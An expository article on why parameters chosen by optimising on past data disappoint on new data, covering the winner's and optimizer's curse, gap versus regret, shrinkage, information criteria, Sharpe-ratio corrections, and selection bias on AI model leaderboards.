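# Why parameters optimised on past data disappoint on new data, and how bootstrap quantile selection tries to prevent it

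## Choosing parameters on a sample: the setting and the terms

Parameter selection means choosing the settings of a model or decision rule by comparing how different settings perform on existing data. It is routine in statistics, machine learning, operations research and finance. The setting that did best on the old data usually does worse on new data than its past performance suggested. Statisticians understand the causes fairly well, but the remedies are more disputed. One family of remedies uses the bootstrap, which builds many artificial datasets by resampling the observed one. These methods favour settings that do tolerably well across all the artificial datasets over the setting that did best on the original.

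### Candidates, scores and the plain rule

Someone must choose among a set of candidates after seeing only a finite sample of data from an unknown source. A candidate is one setting of whatever is open to choice, such as a shop's order quantity or the weights of a neural network. A score measures how well each candidate does on a dataset. The true performance of candidate $\theta$, written $V(\theta)$, is its score on unlimited data from the source, and $\hat V(\theta)$ is its score on the sample.

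The aim is a candidate with a high $V$. Since nobody can observe $V$, the obvious course is to put $\hat V$ in its place and take the candidate with the best score on the sample:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta} \hat V(\theta)$$

This is plain optimisation, and different fields have different names for it. Machine learning researchers usually work with a loss, where smaller is better, and call the expected loss "risk", so they call the rule empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Operations researchers call it sample average approximation. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, prefers "empirical optimization", partly because the quantity being optimised need not be an average. It may, for instance, measure extreme losses.

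The rule has some basis in statistics. If the score is an average over observations and a single candidate is fixed before anyone looks at the data, the sample score is an unbiased estimate of the true one, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes. It will be too high in some samples and too low in others, but the errors cancel on average. This guarantee does not cover a candidate that the same data helped to pick.

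### Parameters and hyperparameters

An algorithm makes some choices itself, and people or a second program must make the others. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative. The program uses logistic regression, which gives a weight to each word or short phrase, adds up the weights of those in a review, and converts the total into a probability that the review is positive. These weights are the parameters, and the fitting algorithm finds the ones that best match a set of labelled reviews.

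Before the algorithm can run, someone must set seven hyperparameters, including how long the phrases may be, whether to drop very common words, and how heavily to penalise large weights. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) defines a hyperparameter as a variable to set before applying the algorithm to the data, and which the algorithm does not itself select. The usual way to choose is to fit the model once for each setting under consideration and compare the results. The choice can matter a good deal. In the experiment that Franceschi and colleagues reproduce, logistic regression with all seven hyperparameters tuned classified 91.56% of reviews correctly, almost the same as one neural network of the time (91.58%) and slightly below another (92.22%).

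Some hyperparameters exist to restrain the fit, so they can't usefully be chosen in the same pass that fits the model to the training data. A penalty on large weights, for example, always makes it harder to match the training data, so an algorithm choosing the penalty on that data would always pick the weakest one available. Practitioners therefore hold back part of the data, the validation set, and compare settings on that.

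Choosing hyperparameters is subject to the same problems as fitting weights, even though the validation set is separate from the training set. Both are choices made on a sample, only on different parts of it. *Practical recommendations* observes that a second learning algorithm can be wrapped around the first to set its hyperparameters, and that the combination then looks from outside like one algorithm with nothing left to set. If someone tries fifty settings on a validation set and keeps the best, the winner's validation score tends to overstate how well it will do on new data. Judging the final model therefore takes a third set of data, the test set, as Franceschi and colleagues point out.

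Whether a score is in-sample depends on which choice is being discussed. *In-sample performance* here means how well a candidate does on the data used to choose it, which for a hyperparameter may well be the validation set. *Out-of-sample performance* means how well the chosen candidate does on data not used to choose it.

### A running example: the lookback window

Momentum trading is an example of a strategy with only one parameter, the length of the lookback window. This is the recent stretch of time over which the trader measures the change in an asset's price. The trader buys if the price has risen over the window and sells if it has fallen, which includes selling borrowed holdings to profit from a further fall. The trader repeats this as new prices arrive.

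The length of the lookback period can reverse the decision. Suppose an asset stood at 100 a year ago, 120 three months ago and 110 today. Over twelve months it has gained 10%, so the rule is to buy. Over three months it has lost about 8%, so the rule is to sell.

Published research supports the rule. *Time Series Momentum* (Moskowitz, Ooi and Pedersen, 2012) examined 58 futures and forward contracts (agreements to trade something later at a price fixed now) on share indices, currencies, commodities and government bonds, over more than 25 years. An instrument's return over the past twelve months predicted its future return, and the effect lasted for about a year before partly reversing. *Information ratio analysis of momentum strategies* (2014) compared performance across windows and found a similar pattern. Momentum worked for windows of up to a year, then weakened, with the lowest performance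 at around two years. A search for the best window can therefore pick up a real effect, but the useful windows cover a wide range, and the data are the only basis for choosing between, say, six months and nine.

Oliveira, Guzman and Firoozye (2025), in *(Non-Parametric) Bootstrap Robust Optimization for Portfolios and Trading Strategies*, used this rule to test a method of choosing parameters by quantiles of resampled performance. They split the price history into a training part (80%) and a test part (20%), chose a window for each asset on the training part, and applied it to the test part. Plain optimisation here means keeping the window with the best score on the training prices, and they used two different scores.

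One is the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, i.e. reward per unit of variability. Strictly the return is the excess over what a riskless deposit would have paid. Analysts usually state the ratio per year, and for daily returns they multiply by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days:

$$\text{Sharpe} = \frac{\text{mean}(r_t - r_f)}{\text{sd}(r_t - r_f)}\times\sqrt{252}$$

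A strategy with an average daily excess return of 0.03% and a daily standard deviation of 1% has an annualised Sharpe ratio of about 0.48. The conversion from daily to yearly is exact only when returns on different days are uncorrelated, and Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, warned against routinely converting monthly figures the same way. Lo's more basic point is that the mean and standard deviation are both estimates, so any Sharpe ratio computed from past returns contains estimation error.

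The other score is *maximum drawdown*, the largest fall in value from a peak to a later low within a period. If an account goes from 100 to 130, drops to 104, climbs to 140 and ends at 126, the falls are 20% and 10%, and the maximum drawdown is 20%. A smaller drawdown is better, so plain optimisation picks the window with the smallest maximum drawdown.

Unlike the Sharpe ratio, drawdown depends on the order of returns and the length of the period. *Maximum drawdown, recovery, and momentum* (2014) points out that shuffling a series changes its maximum drawdown. If the two falls in the example had come back to back, the drawdown would have been 28%, with the same final value and Sharpe ratio. Extending a period can deepen the worst fall but never make it shallower, so a drawdown over eight years is not directly comparable with one over two years, even for the same strategy.

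### The gap and the regret

Two quantities describe how badly a choice has turned out, and people often mix them up. The *generalisation gap* is in-sample minus out-of-sample performance, so a positive gap is a shortfall on new data. *Regret* is how much worse the chosen candidate truly is than the best candidate available. With $\theta^*$ for the candidate that is truly best, and with enough new data for out-of-sample performance to settle at its true value,

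$$\text{gap} = \hat V(\hat\theta) - V(\hat\theta), \qquad \text{regret} = V(\theta^*) - V(\hat\theta).$$

The gap is the difference between one candidate's true value and its past record, while regret is the difference between the true values of two candidates.

Signs and names vary between authors. Machine learning texts usually define the generalisation gap as test loss minus training loss. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022) shows that for classification errors this equals training accuracy minus test accuracy, so a shortfall is positive either way. Oliveira and colleagues report shortfalls in the Sharpe ratio as negative numbers. Lam uses "optimality gap" as a synonym for regret, which is a different quantity from the generalisation gap.

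Invented figures for three lookback windows show how far the two measures can part company:

| Window | In-sample Sharpe ratio | True Sharpe ratio | Gap if chosen | Regret if chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 6 months | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 12 months | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Plain optimisation picks the three-month window. Its Sharpe ratio then falls from 0.90 to 0.40, but that is only 0.10 below the best window on the list. A more cautious method that happened to pick twelve months would have results that held up almost perfectly, but it would earn half as much per unit of risk. The extreme case is a strategy that never trades. It is the equivalent of a predictor that always outputs zero, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes as generalising perfectly but almost always being useless.

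There is a connection between the two, but it depends on how the choice was made. Regret splits into three parts:

$$\text{regret} = \big[V(\theta^*) - \hat V(\theta^*)\big] + \big[\hat V(\theta^*) - \hat V(\hat\theta)\big] + \big[\hat V(\hat\theta) - V(\hat\theta)\big]$$

The last bracket is the gap. The first is the truly best candidate's true score minus its sample score. For a score that averages over observations, this difference is zero on average, because which candidate is truly best does not depend on the sample. The middle bracket is the truly best candidate's sample score minus the chosen candidate's. Plain optimisation chooses the candidate with the top sample score, so this bracket is never positive. For scores that are averages, plain optimisation's average regret is therefore no larger than its average gap, and a small average gap means small average regret.

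A method that deliberately does not choose the top scorer loses this guarantee. It may shrink the gap while enlarging the middle bracket, as the twelve-month window does (0 + 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30). A smaller gap than plain optimisation's therefore doesn't show that a cautious method gives better results, which has to be judged by performance on new data.

The *standard error* of an estimate is the standard deviation it would have across many samples of the same size from the same source. For a yearly Sharpe ratio computed from independent daily returns, it is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 0.3 for ten years of data. A *quantile* of a set of results is the value below which a given share of them fall. If a window's Sharpe ratio is below 0.2 in a quarter of many replays of history, 0.2 is its 25% quantile, or 25th percentile.

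History happens only once, and the bootstrap tries to imitate repeated runs of it. With a standard error of 0.3, a window whose true Sharpe ratio is 0.40 will seldom have a measured ratio of 0.90 in a ten-year sample, but a trader who tries dozens of windows and keeps the best is selecting for such lucky results.

Why, and by how much, is the chosen candidate's score misleading when each candidate's score taken alone is about right on average? Does choosing differently, such as by a low or middle quantile of resampled performance, improve results on new data, or does it only give a more modest forecast of the same results?

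## Why the best-looking candidate is overestimated

A sample score is right on average for a candidate fixed in advance. Plain optimisation, however, picks the candidate with the highest score, whether that score comes from a good candidate or a large positive error. The winning score therefore tends to exceed the candidate's true value, a bias called the *winner's curse*. Fitting continuous parameters makes this bias larger, but it appears even when someone only compares three finished candidates.

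The name "winner's curse" comes from auctions. In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell described what happens when several companies bid for drilling rights of unknown value. Even if the companies' estimates are right on average, the highest bidder has usually guessed too high, so it tends to overpay. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that a single decision maker choosing among several options has the same problem even without rivals, and gave the problem its second name.

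### The proof

With $\hat\theta$ again the top scorer on the sample and $\theta^*$ the truly best candidate,

$$\hat V(\hat\theta) - V(\hat\theta) \;\ge\; \hat V(\hat\theta) - V(\theta^*) \;\ge\; \hat V(\theta^*) - V(\theta^*).$$

The first step holds because no candidate has a higher true value than $\theta^*$, so replacing $V(\hat\theta)$ with $V(\theta^*)$ subtracts at least as much. The second holds because no candidate has a higher sample score than $\hat\theta$. The right side is the truly best candidate's error, which averages zero, so the average of the left side, the generalisation gap, cannot be negative.

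*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) presents the argument in this form. It requires only that the estimates be unbiased. The errors may be correlated and have any distribution, and some candidates may be much noisier than others. The average gap is strictly positive whenever there is some chance that a candidate other than $\theta^*$ gets the top score.

### How large the overstatement is

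Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three alternatives that are all worth zero. Each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The best-looking alternative is the one with the largest of the three errors, which averages 0.85. Since the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, the winner's score is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average for any three equally good candidates with independent normal errors of the same size.

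The same calculation works for any number of candidates $N$. All $N$ errors lie below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^N$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. This gives the distribution of the largest error, whose mean is

$$m_N = \int x \, N\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

with $\varphi$ the normal density. The last column of the table applies this to the lookback windows. Five years of data give an annual Sharpe ratio a standard error of about $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$, and the column shows the best Sharpe ratio to expect when all the strategies tested are worthless.

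| Independent, equally good candidates | Overstatement of the winner, in standard errors | Expected best Sharpe ratio, five years, no real effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 |

A trader who tests ten independent windows on prices with no momentum should expect the best to show a Sharpe ratio of about 0.69, which would look respectable. The overstatement grows more slowly as candidates are added. Going from one candidate to ten adds 1.54 standard errors, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73. *Backtesting and Validation* gives a ceiling of $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard errors, which is about 3.7 for 1,000 candidates.

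In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) turned this into a practical limit. They advised trying no more than 45 variations of a strategy on five years of daily prices, because the expected best Sharpe ratio from 45 independent tries reaches 1.0 even if every variation is worthless. They also complained that analysts rarely report how many variations they tried, so investors cannot judge the one on offer. A longer record reduces the expected best ratio only in proportion to the square root of its length, so twenty years of data would halve every figure in the last column.

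### Similar candidates and noisy candidates

Backtest results for real lookback windows are correlated. A six-month and a seven-month rule hold the same position on most days, so their returns and luck are nearly the same. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of correlation with two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's score is too high on average. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the winner's score is right on average.

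For errors that all have the same standard error $\sigma$ and the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, we can split each error into a shared part and a private part:

$$\hat V_i - V_i = \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,G + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\varepsilon_i\right).$$

The shared part $G$ raises or lowers every candidate equally, so it doesn't affect which one wins, and it averages zero. Only the private parts therefore contribute to the expected overstatement, which for equally good candidates is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times the figure in the table. If the ten windows' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected best Sharpe ratio falls from 0.69 to 0.49. At a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 0.22.

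Yang and Chen (2026) used this model in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* to ask how many independent tries a family of related AI models amounts to. In their scenarios, a company that tests 27 sibling models and submits the best needs the same margin over a competitor for a statistically significant lead as if it had tested between 5 and 19 independent models. They warn against using the family's average correlation, because many near-copies plus one odd variant have a high average, yet the odd one still adds a separate chance of a lucky score. Similarly, a trader who tests windows of six, seven, eight and twenty-four months has made closer to two independent tries than one.

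When some scores are noisier than others, picking the highest score also tends to favour the noisier candidates. Suppose one strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.50 and a twenty-year record, and another has a true ratio of 0.30 and a two-year record. Their standard errors are about 0.22 and 0.71. With independent normal errors, the worse strategy shows the higher ratio 39% of the time, against 26% if both had twenty-year records. When it wins, its measured ratio averages about 0.96, more than three times its true value. When the better strategy wins, its measured ratio is too high by only about 0.04 on average. The effect is stronger in a long list, because the candidates with the least reliable scores fill the top.

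### A score that is too high and a choice that is wrong

The gap and the regret are separate harms, since the winner's score can be too high even when the choice is right. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, connect the two with an identity, which in the notation used here reads

$$\underbrace{\hat V(\hat\theta) - V(\hat\theta)}_{\text{gap}} = \underbrace{V(\theta^*) - V(\hat\theta)}_{\text{regret}} + \underbrace{\hat V(\hat\theta) - V(\theta^*)}_{\text{excess over the true best}}.$$

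In Smith and Winkler's second example, three alternatives have true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, and the estimates again have a standard error of one. The overstatements and probabilities below come from *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The regret figures are calculated directly from the same set-up.

| Separation Δ | Average overstatement (gap) | Chance of choosing the best | Average regret |
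|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.05 |

When the alternatives are equally good, the score is badly wrong but the choice does no harm, because any other would have been as good. When neighbouring alternatives are one standard error apart, more than half of the disappointment is regret, the real loss from picking the wrong alternative. At two standard errors the share is about three quarters, but mistakes are rare by then, so both the disappointment and the regret are small. Regret is largest, at about a third of a standard error, when neighbouring alternatives are roughly 0.8 standard errors apart. At that spacing, mistakes are still common and the differences are large enough for them to matter.

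The correction matters because the 2006 paper gave much smaller overstatements, such as 0.22 instead of 0.54 at a separation of one. Smith and Winkler attributed this to an error in their simulation. The original figures are within about a hundredth of the last term of the identity, which is the winner's score minus the true value of the best alternative and so leaves out the loss from choosing wrongly.

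Which harm matters more depends on the decision. The trader with ten worthless windows loses nothing by picking the wrong one. The mistake is to trade at all, and pay trading costs, because of a Sharpe ratio of 0.69. An inflated score does harm when someone uses it to decide whether to go ahead, how much to invest, or whether the winner beats something that was not on the list. Gelman (2026) makes the same distinction in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, describing the curse as an over-optimistic estimate of what the choice will bring, which does not necessarily mean that the optimiser is making bad decisions.

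Berman and colleagues compared corrections in simulated experiments where a company tries two versions of something and keeps the better one. No correction was best for every purpose. When the two versions were equally good or nearly so, cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the winner. It chooses on one part of the data and estimates on another, then swaps the parts. No method had lower regret than taking the version with the higher average and leaving the estimates uncorrected. This makes sense, since a method that sets data aside for estimation has less left for making the choice.

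### Shrinking the estimates before choosing

Smith and Winkler's own remedy is Bayesian. Before looking at the scores, the decision maker writes down a prior, i.e. a distribution describing how good candidates of this kind usually are. Each noisy score then moves towards the centre of the prior, and the decision maker ranks candidates by the adjusted scores. With a normal prior of mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and a score with independent normal error and standard error $\sigma_i$, the adjusted score is

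$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}\,\big(\hat V_i - m\big).$$

The fraction is how much of the score's distance from the prior mean to keep. It is close to one for a precise score and close to zero for a very noisy one.

Suppose the trader thinks that the true Sharpe ratios of such strategies centre on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. With five years of data, each measured ratio shrinks to a fraction 0.09/(0.09 + 0.20), or about 0.31, of its value. A best window with a measured ratio of 0.69 shrinks to 0.21, and a runner-up with 0.45 shrinks to 0.14. The trader still picks the same window, because shrinking every score towards zero by the same proportion can't change their order. With equal noise and a common prior, shrinkage therefore corrects the forecast but doesn't change out-of-sample performance, unless the lower forecast persuades the trader not to trade.

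Shrinkage can change the ranking when some candidates are measured with more noise than others. Suppose one strategy has a measured ratio of 0.55 over twenty years and another has 0.95 over two years. Shrinkage multiplies these ratios by 0.64 and 0.15, giving scores of 0.35 and 0.14, so the order reverses. Here shrinkage can improve the choice as well as the forecast, because noisy candidates become less likely to win by luck. Different prior means can also reverse the order, for instance if the trader has independent reasons to expect more from windows shorter than a year.

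If the prior is right, the winner's curse no longer biases the adjusted scores. Each score is the average true value of its candidate given all the data. The choice of winner depends only on the same data, so knowing which candidate won does not change that average.

The difficulty is knowing the distributions, and Ben-Haim asks in lecture notes where they are supposed to come from. They can be estimated from the candidates themselves. With independent errors, the variance of the measured scores across candidates is roughly the variance of their true values, $\tau^2$, plus the noise variance, so subtracting the known noise variance gives an estimate of $\tau^2$. If the scores of ten windows differ no more than they would by luck, the estimate is zero and all ten shrink to the same value. Ten scores are not much to estimate a variance from, though. If the estimated prior is too wide, some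 of the overstatement remains, and if it is too narrow, the scores of good candidates shrink too much.

### Best-of-many on an AI leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and a statistical model converts the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some companies could test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 such variants before releasing Llama 4, by the paper's count. A company that does this is using plain optimisation to choose among its own variants and publishing the in-sample score.

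The operators, LMArena, first answered, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." The programmer Simon Willison rightly objected that this skips the issue of cherry-picking. If a company releases whichever variant scored highest, selection still inflates the published score.

The size of the effect is disputed. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the expected top score by about 50 points. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* called the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrary, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The disagreement is partly about what to count. Singh and colleagues simulated variants that truly differ in quality, so some of their 50 points comes from finding a better model. LMArena reasonably regards that part as what the leaderboard is meant to reward,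 because picking a better model improves true performance and only the part of the score due to luck is a winner's curse. The expected maximum of 50 equally good candidates is about 2.25 standard errors above their true score, so 11 points would correspond to a standard error of about 5 points per variant.

Singh and colleagues also ran a live test with two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. Both observations are correct, and together they illustrate the curse, since a company free to publish either score would publish 1069. If the margins are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 10 points. The higher score of two equal variants would then be about 6 points too high on average, and the highest of 27 about 20 points too high.

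Votes cast after a model's release played no part in choosing it, so a score based only on those votes is unbiased. If the score pools old votes with new ones, the bias shrinks gradually. An inflation of 11 points from 3,000 votes would still be between 6 and 7 points after 2,000 more. LMArena first promised to label scores "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had come in, but only where a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The platform is now called Arena, and its rules, last updated in April (Arena, 2026), still let companies test several variants but apply the label to any model that a company tested anonymously before release.

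The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high even without private testing, because a leaderboard itself selects among models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) used a bootstrap-based correction to estimate how far the top scores on 14 language-model benchmarks exceed the leaders' true performance. The estimates range from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points, and the largest is for a benchmark with only 50 tasks. To check the correction, they ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The winner's score fell by 2.38 points on average, and the correction removed all but 0.73 points of that drop. Both figures are for half-sized benchmarks, where the bias should be about 1.4 times as large as on the full ones.

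Of 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, two tied for the top score of 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this score is 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were less than 0.9 points.

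## Why fitting more parameters widens the gap

The trader who tests ten lookback windows has ten chances of a lucky score. Suppose the trader instead gives each window a weight, and an algorithm finds the ten weights with the best past performance. There are now infinitely many candidates, but the overstatement stays finite because noise affects similar weightings in nearly the same way. The size of the overstatement depends on how many independent ways the algorithm can adjust the model to fit the noise, which for a simple model is about the number of parameters.

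### Half flattery, half real loss

The argument is easiest with a loss, so the gap here is the loss on new data minus the loss on the sample. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss on unlimited data and $\hat L(\theta)$ the average over $n$ observations. The true optimum $\theta^*$ minimises $L$, and the fitted setting $\hat\theta$ minimises $\hat L$. A smooth curve is flat at its lowest point, so its height nearby depends mainly on its curvature. Expanding both losses to second order around their minima, which lie close together in a large sample, gives

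$$L(\hat\theta) \approx L(\theta^*) + D, \qquad \hat L(\theta^*) \approx \hat L(\hat\theta) + D, \qquad D = \tfrac12(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at $\theta^*$. The same $D$ appears twice because, with enough data, the two losses curve in nearly the same way.

Suppose a single parameter has true loss $(\theta-3)^2+1$, and noise moves the minimum of the sample loss to 3.5 without changing the curve's shape. The loss at 3.5 is then 0.25 lower than at 3 on the sample, but 0.25 higher on new data. Both differences grow equally as the noise moves the minimum further from 3.

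Putting the two expansions together,

$$L(\hat\theta)-\hat L(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \underbrace{D}_{\text{real loss}} + \underbrace{L(\theta^*)-\hat L(\theta^*)}_{\text{zero on average}} + \underbrace{D}_{\text{flattery}}.$$

About half of the average gap is flattery, which is how much better the fitted setting scores than the true optimum on the sample. The other half is regret, which is how much worse the fitted setting is expected to perform than the true optimum on new data. Reporting expected performance honestly removes the flattery but doesn't make the fitted setting perform any better. Only choosing a better setting reduces the regret, and Lam's 2021 impossibility theorem limits how much generic remedies can reduce it in large samples.

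In Smith and Winkler's example with three alternatives, regret's share of the gap depended on how far apart the alternatives were. A continuous parameter offers candidates at every distance from the optimum, and regret's share settles near half.

Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, give the size of the gap for plain optimisation:

$$\text{average gap} \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(H^{-1}J\big),$$

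where $J$ measures how much the slope of the loss at $\theta^*$ varies from one observation to the next. The trace is a sum with one term for each parameter, and none of the terms is negative. More parameters therefore usually mean a wider gap, and more data a narrower one. Noisy observations raise $J$ and widen the gap. A sharply curved loss raises $H$ and narrows it, because the data then pin the parameters down.

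### A regression with 20 parameters

In linear regression, both halves of the gap can be calculated exactly. Suppose an analyst has 100 observations, each with 20 input variables and an outcome equal to a weighted sum of those inputs plus noise with variance 1. The least squares weights are the 20 that minimise the squared error on the sample.

The noise in the 100 outcomes has 100 independent directions, and a fit with 20 weights can absorb 20 of them. The remaining noise gives an average squared training error of 80/100 = 0.80. The absorbed noise carries into the predictions and adds 20/100 = 0.20 to the error on fresh outcomes at the same inputs, bringing it to 1.20. The true weights would have averaged 1.00 on both sets, so the fit's error is 0.20 lower than theirs on the training data and 0.20 higher on the fresh outcomes.

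New data usually come with new inputs too, and that costs a little more. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, give the gap in that case as $\sigma^2\big(\frac{p}{n}+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\big)$ for $p$ normally distributed inputs and noise variance $\sigma^2$. For the analyst it is 0.45, which puts the error on new data at 1.25. The same formulas cover other numbers of weights:

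| Weights fitted (100 observations) | Training error | Error, same inputs | Error, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 1.80 | 5.21 |
| 95 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 24.75 |

With few weights, real loss makes up half of the gap. As the number of weights approaches the number of observations, the expansion stops being accurate at new inputs, and real loss makes up nearly all of the gap.

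The statistician Bradley Efron called this kind of gap "optimism". He linked it to how strongly each outcome pulls its own prediction. If $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for outcome $y_i$, the optimism at the same inputs is

$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i),$$

whatever the fitting method, as long as the noise is independent with constant variance. For least squares this equals $2\sigma^2p/n$, or 0.40 for the analyst. A method that restrains the fit lets each outcome pull less on its own prediction, so it has less optimism with the same number of weights.

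Akaike's information criterion applies the same correction to probability models. The loss is now minus the log-likelihood, where the log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the data. If the model is correct, $H$ and $J$ are equal, the trace is the number of parameters $k$, and the total log-likelihood is too high by $k$ on average. Akaike's rule therefore subtracts $k$ and prefers the model with the highest result. The usual form multiplies everything by minus two, giving $2k - 2\ell$ for a log-likelihood $\ell$, so the lowest value is best. The expansion behind the criterion needs many observations per parameter. Karjadi (2023), in *Bootstrap-based bias correction for the out-of-sample Sharpe ratio*, gives a small-sample version, which raises the penalty from 40 to about 51 for 20 parameters and 100 observations.

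Many familiar corrections account only for how much fitting lowers the error on past data. The adjusted $R^2$, a standard measure of regression fit, divides the analyst's total squared error by 80 instead of 100 and arrives at 1.00. That is the right error for the true weights, but the analyst has only the fitted weights, whose error on new data will be 1.25. Paulsen and Söhl (2016), in *Noise Fit, Estimation Error and a Sharpe Information Criterion*, make this point about significance tests in general. The tests check whether the true model has any predictive power, while someone about to use a fitted model needs to know how well the fitted version will predict.

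### Correcting the score of any decision

Efron's and Akaike's corrections were made for prediction errors and likelihoods, and later researchers had to work out corrections for other losses one at a time. Giessing and He (2018), in *On the Predictive Risk in Misspecified Quantile Regression*, worked out the correction for quantile regression, which predicts a chosen quantile of an outcome instead of its average. The optimism there depends on the number of inputs, the quantile level, and how densely the outcomes cluster around the prediction.

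The Optimizer's Information Criterion (OIC) of Iyengar and colleagues covers decisions in general. A shop that sets its order quantity from past demand, for example, has a cost $h$ that depends on the order $x$ and on each day's demand $\xi_i$. The data determine parameters $\hat\theta$, and these determine the order $x^*(\hat\theta)$. The criterion corrects the average past cost as follows:

$$\text{OIC} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n h\big(x^*(\hat\theta);\xi_i\big)\;-\;\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_\theta h\big(x^*(\hat\theta);\xi_i\big)^{\!\top}\,\widehat{\mathrm{IF}}(\xi_i).$$

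Each term in the second sum is the product of the influence function $\widehat{\mathrm{IF}}(\xi_i)$, which measures how far observation $i$ pulled the parameters, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta h$, which measures how the cost on that observation responds to a change in them. A day of unusually high demand raises the chosen order a little, and the higher order lowers the cost on that day. The product is therefore negative, and subtracting it adds this artificial saving back to the cost.

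When we estimate an average by least squares, the correction is twice the sample variance divided by $n$, which matches Efron's $2\sigma^2p/n$ with $p = 1$. Akaike's criterion is the special case in which the loss is the negative log-likelihood.

OIC requires solving the optimisation problem only once, whereas cross-validation, the usual alternative, solves it again for each part of the data left out. But OIC needs derivatives of the cost, a formula for the influence function, a unique optimum and plenty of data. Iyengar and colleagues extend it to some costs with kinks, including the shop's. Like any estimate from a finite sample, the corrected score still contains random error, which is often larger than the bias when the model has few parameters.

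More accurate performance estimates can also lead to better choices. Iyengar and colleagues tested OIC on a portfolio of 40 assets with 100 observations, using a method that minimises the cost under the worst distribution within some distance of the observed data. Distance zero is plain optimisation, and larger distances are more cautious. Distance zero always has the lowest uncorrected past cost. OIC followed the true cost closely enough to find the best distance, which was greater than zero. The correction is larger for plain optimisation than for the cautious settings, so it can change their ranking. Shrinkage changed the ranking of strategies with unequal track records for the same reason.

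### The same split for Sharpe ratios

Paulsen and Söhl worked out the correction for the Sharpe ratio. Suppose a trader combines several strategies, choosing weights for the highest in-sample ratio $\hat\rho$ over $T$ years, and $k$ of the weights are free once the overall size of the positions is set aside. An unbiased estimate of the out-of-sample ratio is then

$$\hat\rho - \frac{k}{2T\hat\rho} - \frac{k}{2T\hat\rho},$$

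where the first deduction is for flattery, which they call noise fit, and the second for the real loss, or estimation error. The exact equality of the two holds only for long records. With six strategies (five free weights), ten years of data and an in-sample ratio of 1.0, the estimate is 0.5. The best possible weights would earn about 0.75, so a trader who corrects only for flattery still expects too much.

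The right correction depends on what the investor wants to maximise. Paulsen and Söhl simulated 100 markets with five years of data and used each criterion to decide how many to trade. Half the markets had true Sharpe ratios spread between −0.5 and 0.5, and the rest had true ratios of zero. Their Sharpe criterion led to an average out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of 0.89, against 0.36 for Akaike's. Akaike's did better on average return less a penalty for variance. An investor maximising that measure takes positions that are too large when the estimates are too optimistic, and Akaike's criterion corrects for this. The Sharpe ratio needs no such correction because it does not depend on position size.

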